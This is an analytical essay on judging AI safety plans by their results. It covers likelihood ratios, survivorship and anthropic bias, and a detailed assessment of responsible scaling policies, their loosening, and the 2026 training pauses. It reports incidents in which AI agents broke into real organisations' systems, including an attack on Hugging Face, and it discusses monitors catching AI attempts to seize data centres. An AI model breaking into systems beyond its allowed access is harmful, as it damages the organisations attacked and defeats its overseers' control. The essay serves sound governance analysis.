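The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a sound plan succeeds 60% of the time and an unsound one 40%, and the assessor initially gives the plan a 50% chance of being sound. One failure has a likelihood ratio of 40/60, which lowers that chance to 40%. Five independent failures have a ratio of (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, which lowers it from 50% to about 12%.

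These numbers suit a plan that could easily go either way. Other kinds of plan give different results, again starting from 50%:

| Kind of plan | Succeeds if sound | Succeeds if unsound | Probability sound after a success | Probability sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could go either way | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Long shot | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Precaution | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |

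When a long shot fails, the assessor learns almost nothing. Even four independent failures, as with Chan's list of research agendas, would lower the probability only to 42%. A precaution, by contrast, nearly always appears to succeed, so a success is weak evidence, while one failure is a serious warning.

The people in Baron and Hershey's experiments don't seem to have treated the outcome as evidence about the risk. In one experiment, 29 people rated some decisions in which the risk of death was a known 8% and others in which one study put it at 4% and another at 12%. If the two studies are equally credible, a death should raise the estimated risk from 8% to 10%, but it should not change a known risk. People who reasoned this way would therefore react more strongly to the outcome when the risk was uncertain, but the outcome bias did not differ significantly between the two kinds of case.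 With so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

### Five failures with one cause

The outcomes of different AI plans are seldom independent, because the plans depend on the same few companies, funders and governments, and the same events affect them all. For example, the change of American administration in January 2025 affected almost every policy plan the safety community had.

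Suppose a planner's five plans are either all sound or all unsound, and there is a 30% chance of a hostile political climate in which every plan fails. Otherwise, as before, each plan has a 60% chance of success if sound and 40% if unsound. The probability that all five fail is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ = 30.7% if they are sound, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 35.4% if they are unsound. An assessor who sees five failures and knows nothing about the climate should lower the probability that the plans were sound from 50% to 46%. If the failures had been independent, the probability would have fallen to 12%.

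A single plan's failure would have been slightly stronger evidence than all five failures together, lowering the probability to 45%. One failure could easily be due to the plan itself, but when all five plans fail, a hostile climate is by far the most likely explanation. If the assessor can establish that the climate was not hostile, the five failures count in full again and the probability drops to 12%.

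Several successes can share a cause. If AI progress turns out to be slower than people feared, many plans that needed more time will appear to have worked. A funder who backed five of them made one good bet on the pace of progress rather than five separate good bets.

Assessors can get somewhat more independent evidence by judging parts of a plan separately. Several companies may adopt the same monitoring method, or several countries the same reporting rule, at different times and under different governments. If the method or rule fails in most of these places, shared bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation. Platt suggests also considering the size of a failure, since a team learns more about itself from losing by 30 points than from losing by one.

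### The forecasters people remember

Outcomes also affect which plans and forecasters people assess. If 1,000 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all ten right. That person might become famous, and few people would look up the other 999.

Much of Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote, "He got it all right", and then listed three exceptions. Two were events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025. The third was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened.

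Blind guessing would almost never produce such a detailed match. Alexander points out that when Kokotajlo wrote the post, hardly anyone except researchers and hobbyists had talked to an AI. (He says this was two years before ChatGPT, but it was about 16 months.) But Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was helping to write and publicise *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo's record was a reason to read it. He also gave an overall impression instead of scoring the claims one by one.

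How much the post shows about Kokotajlo's skill also depends on what other well-informed people expected at the time. He has recalled that his predictions seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him the predictions seemed about right. If he gave a claim an 80% chance, the insiders gave it 70% and the public gave it 10%, and it came true, the likelihood ratio would favour him over the public by 8 to 1, but over the insiders by only 8 to 7. Even ten independent claims like this, all true, would favour him over the insiders by less than 4 to 1. The post would then mostly be evidence that a small group understood AI better than the public did.

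The insiders reported their agreement from memory years later, and people tend to judge a friend's blog post generously. Forecasts they wrote down in 2021 would be much better evidence. Kokotajlo has also said that the best way to predict unusually well is to look at the right things while nobody else is looking and then extrapolate simply. That takes skill, but it gives less of an advantage now that so many people are watching AI. He considers *AI 2027* more speculative than the earlier post, which mostly extended existing trends, because it describes what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development. His success with the post is therefore better evidence for the first two years of *AI 2027* than for the rest.

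To learn how well AI planners do in general, an assessor would need a sample of plans chosen without regard to their results, such as every strategy proposal posted on one forum in 2021, or a random hundred if there are too many. Choosing the posts with the most votes today would bias the sample, because readers can keep voting after they know what happened. The sample should include plans whose authors gave up, left the field or deleted the page, as well as rejected grant applications, which funders would have to supply. The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are a decent start for 2023, because the interviewers picked the experts before anyone knew who would be right.

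Retrospectives on failures are selective in another way. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. A collection of such inquiries will include plenty of sound plans that had bad luck but leave out unsound plans that had good luck. Anyone who generalizes from it will judge sound methods too harshly and miss the dangers of some unsound ones.

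### Surviving long enough to judge

Selection is most extreme for plans to prevent human extinction. Suppose a hundred copies of the world adopt the same plan, which gives each a 50% chance of survival. People in about fifty of these worlds live to write retrospectives, and all of them can report that humanity survived. Survivors would report the same outcome if the plan had given each world a 5% or 95% chance, although there would be fewer or more surviving worlds.

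In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a related argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate these risks partly from how often such disasters have happened. But people can only look back on a past that left somebody alive, so the record will contain too few of the deadliest events. In a simple model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is then:

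P(catastrophe, given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening (P) and humanity has a 20% chance of surviving it (Q), the chance that survivors will find the disaster in their past is about 2.2%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history alone would therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than four, and the error would be larger for deadlier events.

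The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias such estimates. The formula takes survival for granted, but survival may itself be evidence, because a dangerous world is less likely to have survivors. If P is 10% in one world and 1% in another, the chance that people survive and find no catastrophe in their past is at least 90% in the first and 99% in the second. An assessor who compares those two figures learns as much from a clean record as from any other run of luck, and has no shadow to correct for. An assessor who takes survival for granted compares 97.8% with 99.8% and learns almost nothing.

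Survival should count as evidence about an AI plan, even though nobody could have recorded the opposite outcome. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. People who assess an AI plan are in much the same position, because they were alive before the danger arrived and could have said in advance how likely they were to survive it.

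It will usually be weak evidence, however, because a plan that worked isn't the only explanation for it. Suppose that beforehand an assessor finds three possibilities equally likely:

- AI was never going to kill everyone, so survival was certain.
- AI was dangerous, and the plan raised the chance of survival to 90%.
- AI was dangerous, and the plan did nothing, which left the chance at 50%.

If humanity survives, these possibilities have probabilities of about 42%, 38% and 21%. The chance that the plan helped rises from 33% to only 38%, and the chance that there was never any danger rises more. Even if the danger were so great that a useless plan would have left a 1% chance of survival, survival would practically rule out the third possibility, but it would still be more likely that there was never any danger (52%) than that the plan helped (47%).

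An assessor needs evidence other than survival to tell whether a plan worked or the danger never existed. The most useful evidence would be failures that people survived. If monitors repeatedly caught AI systems trying to seize control of their own data centres, the danger was real and the monitoring had some effect. If good monitors caught nothing in twenty years, the sceptics' explanation that the danger never existed would be more plausible.

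### The date of the verdict

A verdict also depends on how long the assessor waits. Suppose that an unsound safeguard has a 10% chance of a visible disaster each year and a sound one has a 2% chance. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the safeguard is sound should be 54% confident after two years without a disaster and 70% confident after ten. A disaster in the first year would instead lower that confidence to 17%. A single disaster can therefore justify an unfavourable verdict on a precaution, but the evidence for a favourable one builds up slowly over years without a disaster.

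A long research project usually looks like a failure until it produces something. If assessors grade every plan after two years, they will be too harsh on research that needed five and too generous to precautions that have not yet faced a serious test. Funders who act on those grades will misallocate money.

The date matters even more when the assessor chooses it after seeing events. If a sound plan has a good year 60% of the time, and the years are independent, it has a 78% chance of at least one bad year in its first three. A critic who waits for a bad year before writing will usually get one, and a supporter can just as easily wait for a good one. Alexander praised *What 2026 Looks Like* in April 2025, when the period it covered had 21 months left, and he said that the last part remained to be seen. The natural time to grade it in full is the end of 2026. For a plan without an end date,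 the assessor can announce in advance that they will publish a grade every two years, whatever happens.

An assessor can reasonably change their view of whether a plan did good with each new event, as happened with the AI companies' safety commitments during 2026. But they should change their view of whether the plan was a good choice only as far as new events reveal something about the evidence available when it was chosen. If their view of the choice swings back and forth with the news, they are probably judging it by its results.

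## A full assessment of one plan: responsible scaling policies

In the plan Lawrence Chan described, the main way to gain time was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to hold back if its safeguards fall behind its models' dangerous capabilities. ("Scaling" means making AI systems more capable.) ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, developed the idea, and Chan co-wrote its proposal. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals argued for such policies in general a week later.

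### The plan as of September 2023

According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy has five parts. The company names the test results that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, lists the protections it relies on, and explains how it will look for early warning signs. It says whether it is prepared to pause if its protections become inadequate, and it gives outsiders a way to check that it is doing all this.

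Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of its policy on a series of AI safety levels, or ASLs, and put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

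Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to trigger with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model triggered them before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the alarm was genuine. If it was, the company would not resume training until it had put the next level's containment measures in place. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

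Proponents hoped that pauses would be rare. Anthropic (2023) argued that a company that can't scale until it solves a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. If rivals adopted the same rule, they would compete on safety, which Anthropic called a "race to the top". METR thought that both people who feared AI and people who thought the fear was premature could support the rule, since it would stop development only if dangerous capabilities appeared. Companies would also develop testing methods that governments could later require.

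METR raised the main objections itself. Careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so METR suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if it found its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also admitted that nobody knew whether tests could catch the danger without constant false alarms.

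Others doubted that anyone could enforce the policy. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in choosing the board. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the Trust would not be a meaningful check.

METR edited its web page on 26 October 2023, and the opening now includes the statement that voluntary commitments will be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum copy that seems to preserve the earlier wording, has a more enthusiastic passage there, calling the policies "one of the most promising paths forward". METR explains in a footnote that readers had worried the post might seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if one could be achieved globally and reliably.

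The page's most accurate forecast probably dates from October, and the readers who complained deserve some credit for it. Memory would not have helped establish that date, since Chan's retrospective wrongly dates Anthropic's first policy to 2024.

Both documents also contain forecasts that an assessor can check. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months, and that more than one would eventually have a strong policy tested in practice. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be hard to meet and to start to matter within a year or two.

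### Which conditions held

The plan needed companies to build safeguards in time or stop. It needed tests that could show when a model was becoming dangerous. It also needed enough rivals to accept similar limits that a careful company could keep its promise without falling behind.

The safeguards were ready the first time Anthropic needed them, so it did not have to pause. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. That was 20 months after version 1.0, as forecast. The protections included tighter security and classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers.

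OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The declared threshold therefore changed what the company did, but it delayed the release only briefly.

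The tests gave less clear results than the plan required. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and that one set had not been designed around the sixfold margin. It dropped the fixed margin from the policy because the science could not support such a precise figure. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. METR's argument that the policies should appeal to both camps had assumed accurate tests. If interpreting the results takes subjective judgement, the camps can also disagree about what the results show.

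Anthropic also loosened its promises several times before the biggest change:

- In October 2024 it stopped treating an early ability to copy itself as a trigger for ASL-3. A model that showed this ability would now get more testing.
- In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before building models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

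Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For instance, it had come to think that the early self-copying ability was not dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. The update in which it gave up on defining levels in advance also added thresholds beyond ASL-3. The last two changes came within two months of the ASL-3 launch, which looks bad. The innocent explanation is that people examine a requirement most closely when it is about to apply. An assessor could test this by counting the requirements Anthropic tightened at the same stage.

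Chan thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies were the next best after Anthropic's but substantially less strict. He noted that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy. METR was right about how many companies would adopt policies (OpenAI's came out in December 2023) but too hopeful about how strong they would be.

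### The end of the pledge

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment in February 2026.

The new policy has two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It will still delay a highly capable model in two situations:

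- It has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

The policy does not require a delay in the intermediate case, where rivals are close and some are careless. That case was a fair description of the industry in early 2026.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the pledge because it expected it to become a disadvantage. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while talk of safety had not yet gained traction at the federal level.

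In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defended the change by saying that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The first point is plainly true. The second fits METR's escape clause better than it fits version 1.0, in which Anthropic foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition from OpenAI and Google is far less serious than such an emergency.

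The blogger Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. The company had given them reason to rely on its commitment to pause, which its 2023 statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. People who joined or defended Anthropic because of that commitment can reasonably complain, even if the fine print allowed the change.

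Version 3.0 also added commitments. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, it has to say so, describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and get explicit approval from its board and the Trust. These conditions are close to those in METR's escape clause. The company also sets public safety goals and reports on whether it meets them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early, though this is Anthropic's own assessment.

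Zvi describes the new document as a plan of action, not a set of commitments, which seems right. He also cites a test from the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

### Effects and credit

People who judge this plan by the pauses it caused will underrate it, because a policy that pushes a company to build safeguards early removes the need to pause. Anthropic counts this push as one of the policy's successes, and the ASL-3 launch supports the claim. The company had in effect published a deadline, and it met that deadline. But it also had commercial reasons to stop its product from helping with weapons and to protect its models from theft. The policy probably led to earlier and stricter safeguards, but only internal schedules could show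 by how much.

Published safety frameworks spread widely. Longterm Wiki's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a machine-written summary that needs checking, lists 16 companies that signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and 20 that had published frameworks by December 2025. The signatories agreed to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The wiki also reports that the rating group SaferAI gave the major policies only about 2 out of 5 for specificity.

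GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. As part of its original theory, Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead other companies to write their own, and that these would become industry standards or inform legislation. By February 2026 the company had concluded that only some of these hopes had come true, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

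But by September 2023, Britain's technology secretary and a California state senator were already talking about responsible scaling too, as METR's own footnotes show. That July, the large AI companies had also made voluntary commitments at the White House that included testing for dangerous capabilities. Either governments would have reached the idea anyway, or METR had been influencing them before it published. Drafts and meeting notes from that summer, the kind of evidence used in process tracing, could settle which.

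Without METR and Anthropic, companies would probably still have promised to test their models and publish something about safety. These two added a duty to stop when tests gave certain results, and that is the part that has survived least well. California's law requires a company to publish a framework, but largely lets it choose its own thresholds and what to do when it reaches them. METR and Anthropic therefore deserve a good deal of credit for the form that frameworks took, and less for companies having them at all.

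### The alternatives in 2023

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a public and verifiable six-month pause, which governments were to impose if companies refused. Companies would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

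The letter called for an immediate pause, while METR wanted one only after tests had shown danger. An immediate pause would not have depended on good tests, but it would have delayed every company by six months at a time when few people could point to serious harm from the models. A scaling policy required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic in 2023, which made it feasible but also meant that adopting it revealed little about how the company would behave when the sacrifice grew.

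A person could support both proposals by signing the letter and also wanting policies in case it failed. The proposals would have competed if the policies had made politicians think the problem was under control. The readers who persuaded METR to edit its post feared this.

The same worry applies to pursuing legislation first, and the comparison depends mostly on how the policies affected the chance of a law. Suppose, for illustration, that commitments would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if companies kept them, that there was a 30% chance they would, and that a binding law would reduce the risk by 5 points. The commitments alone would then reduce the risk by 0.3 points on average. That benefit would disappear if they made a binding law 6 percentage points less likely, and double if they made one 6 points more likely.

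In June 2026, Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that few policymakers could see a case for strong rules while AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology. He added that good rules would have been hard to write anyway, because nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take. Measures such as transparency laws, he wrote, "felt like all that was possible". His account may be biased, since he has a stake in the matter and was writing in hindsight.

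The record from the time partly supports him. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which concentrates on transparency. So a binding law was a realistic goal in at least one important state, and a bigger effort might have got it through. It is unclear whether the policies helped or hurt that effort. Lawmakers could point to promises companies had already made, and opponents could argue that those promises made a law unnecessary.

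Making no commitments looks worse than the plan. Anthropic would have had only the White House promises and its own intentions, with no published thresholds that outsiders could hold it to. The criticism of version 3.0 was possible only because there was a written pledge to compare it with.

Another option was a pledge that depended on what rivals did from the start, much like the one Anthropic adopted in 2026. METR's escape clause shows that the idea existed. Such a pledge would have sounded weaker in 2023, but people would have known what they could rely on.

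### How the date changes the verdict

| Date | What an assessor could see | Tempting verdict |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies | Promising |
| June 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are ready when needed | Working |
| April 2026 | Anthropic has dropped its pledge, and rivals' policies are weaker | Failing |
| September 2026 | Companies have paused some training after break-ins | Rescued, perhaps |
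| December 2026 | Anthropic has delayed its next model without an incident | Hard to say |

Chan judged voluntary commitments in April 2026, when the evidence looked worst. He called them unlikely to hold, but qualified them in brackets as "unilateral". This matters because Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge was that it had been making it alone. His evidence is of little use for judging a promise that binds several companies, since none had tried an enforceable one.

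Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their agents broke into real organisations' systems. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

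These pauses don't refute Chan's doubt that companies would keep promises to stop, because Anthropic stopped some training without having promised to. In April it had added a sentence to its policy to clarify that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. The summer showed that voluntary restraint was possible after a fright, but the plan was supposed to stop a company before anything went wrong.

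### What caused the pauses

The incidents are the best explanation for the summer pauses. The pauses came within weeks of the break-ins and covered the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises the two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down: AI was getting better at building more advanced AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither reason was that a model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

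OpenAI's pause of internal work on Astra is the main exception. The company announced the pause along with its warning about the Critical level, so its policy clearly shaped the response. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. An assessor would want to know whether OpenAI would have read its test results as cautiously without a recent incident.

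Outside pressure is harder to separate from the incidents that caused it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had just brought safety fears to a wide public, and that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of a share sale. The American government pushed the other way, with President Trump rejecting a slowdown. If pressure mattered, it probably came from staff, journalists and worried customers.

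Events in November are a better test of the plan. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. By 10 November the company had also changed the filing for its stock-market listing to state that it "has met", rather than "may imminently meet", its own threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. Techkoll's article is AI-written and relays other outlets, so an assessor should check the filing. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, and the company's shares began trading the next day.

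On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's next steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

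Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had decided that the next model needed a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. It was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued.

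This is the closest any company has come to the 2023 plan. Anthropic had reportedly crossed a threshold, found its safeguards inadequate and held back its next model without waiting for an accident. The important difference is that Anthropic now decides when the delay ends. Version 1.0 allowed training to resume only when published measures were in place, but in 2026 Anthropic set its own standard and will judge whether it has met it.

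The old pledge might have required a longer delay. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that any company with AI this good at research have security that even top-tier states would struggle to break. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that standard, and at this threshold it plans to fund ambitious research towards it. So the pledge lapsed about nine months before the situation where it might have mattered most.

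The policy may still have influenced the November delay. Because of it, Anthropic had a threshold to measure, staff assigned to watch it, and years of thought about what to do on reaching it. The current version also requires a delay if the company believes it has a significant lead and can't show that the risk is contained. But the September essay, which had already called for slower progress, and the recent shock of the summer could also explain the delay. Marketing is a poor explanation, because Anthropic announced the delay after selling the shares and called such delays costly. Internal minutes citing the threshold as the reason would considerably strengthen the case that the policy influenced the decision.

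Amodei now says only a law can ensure that companies comply. He wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous release, and suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). OpenAI, as described earlier, also wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. Both companies have in effect returned to the 2023 rule, but now ask governments to enforce it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to the frontier to set an example, it makes others race too. If he is right, a plan that made Anthropic's racing look responsible could have done harm even when the company kept its commitments.

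### The verdicts

| Step | Finding | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew | The authors foresaw careless rivals and weak tests. The plain warning about voluntary promises came a month later. | High | September 2023 drafts that already contain the warning |
| Conditions | Safeguards were ready in 2025. Tests grew less clear, rivals' policies were weaker, and Anthropic's pledge lapsed before its hardest test. | High for Anthropic, medium for others | Proof that Anthropic's security in November 2026 met the standard it recommends |
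| The plan's own effect | The policy brought some safeguards forward, so the lack of early pauses is weak evidence against it. | Medium | Internal schedules with the same safeguards on the same dates for other reasons |
| Credit | METR and Anthropic shaped companies' frameworks and the laws based on them. The incidents did more to cause the summer pauses. | Medium | Minutes that give a policy threshold as the reason for a pause, or signs that Google and Meta did not pause after similar incidents |
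| Alternatives | The plan was better than no commitments. Companies would not accept an immediate pause. Legislation first is a close call. | Medium; low for legislation | Lawmakers' records of whether company promises won or lost votes |
| Weight of the outcome | The lost pledge is strong evidence about promises made alone, but weak evidence that the authors chose badly. | Medium | A company that keeps such a promise while falling behind |

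The forecast was fairly good. It was right that several companies would adopt policies, that ASL-3 would matter within two years, that rivals would be the main difficulty and, from October 2023, that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It overestimated how strong the other policies would be and how clear the test results would be.

Proposing the policies in 2023 was a good choice because they required few resources, were feasible, and did not rule out a law. Anthropic's mistake was to let people take a revisable policy for a firm promise. Chan's self-criticism applies better to what came next. By mid-2024, he and others were relying on the policies as the main way to buy time, although METR had warned on the edited page that they were a first step and no substitute for regulation.

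Responsible scaling policies have probably done a modest amount of good so far. Anthropic has better safeguards than it would have had without them, most leading companies publish frameworks, and lawmakers had something to build on. None of this shows that the risk of catastrophe has fallen, and the policies may have weakened the case for stricter laws or made the race look safer than it was. The next evidence is due in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training.
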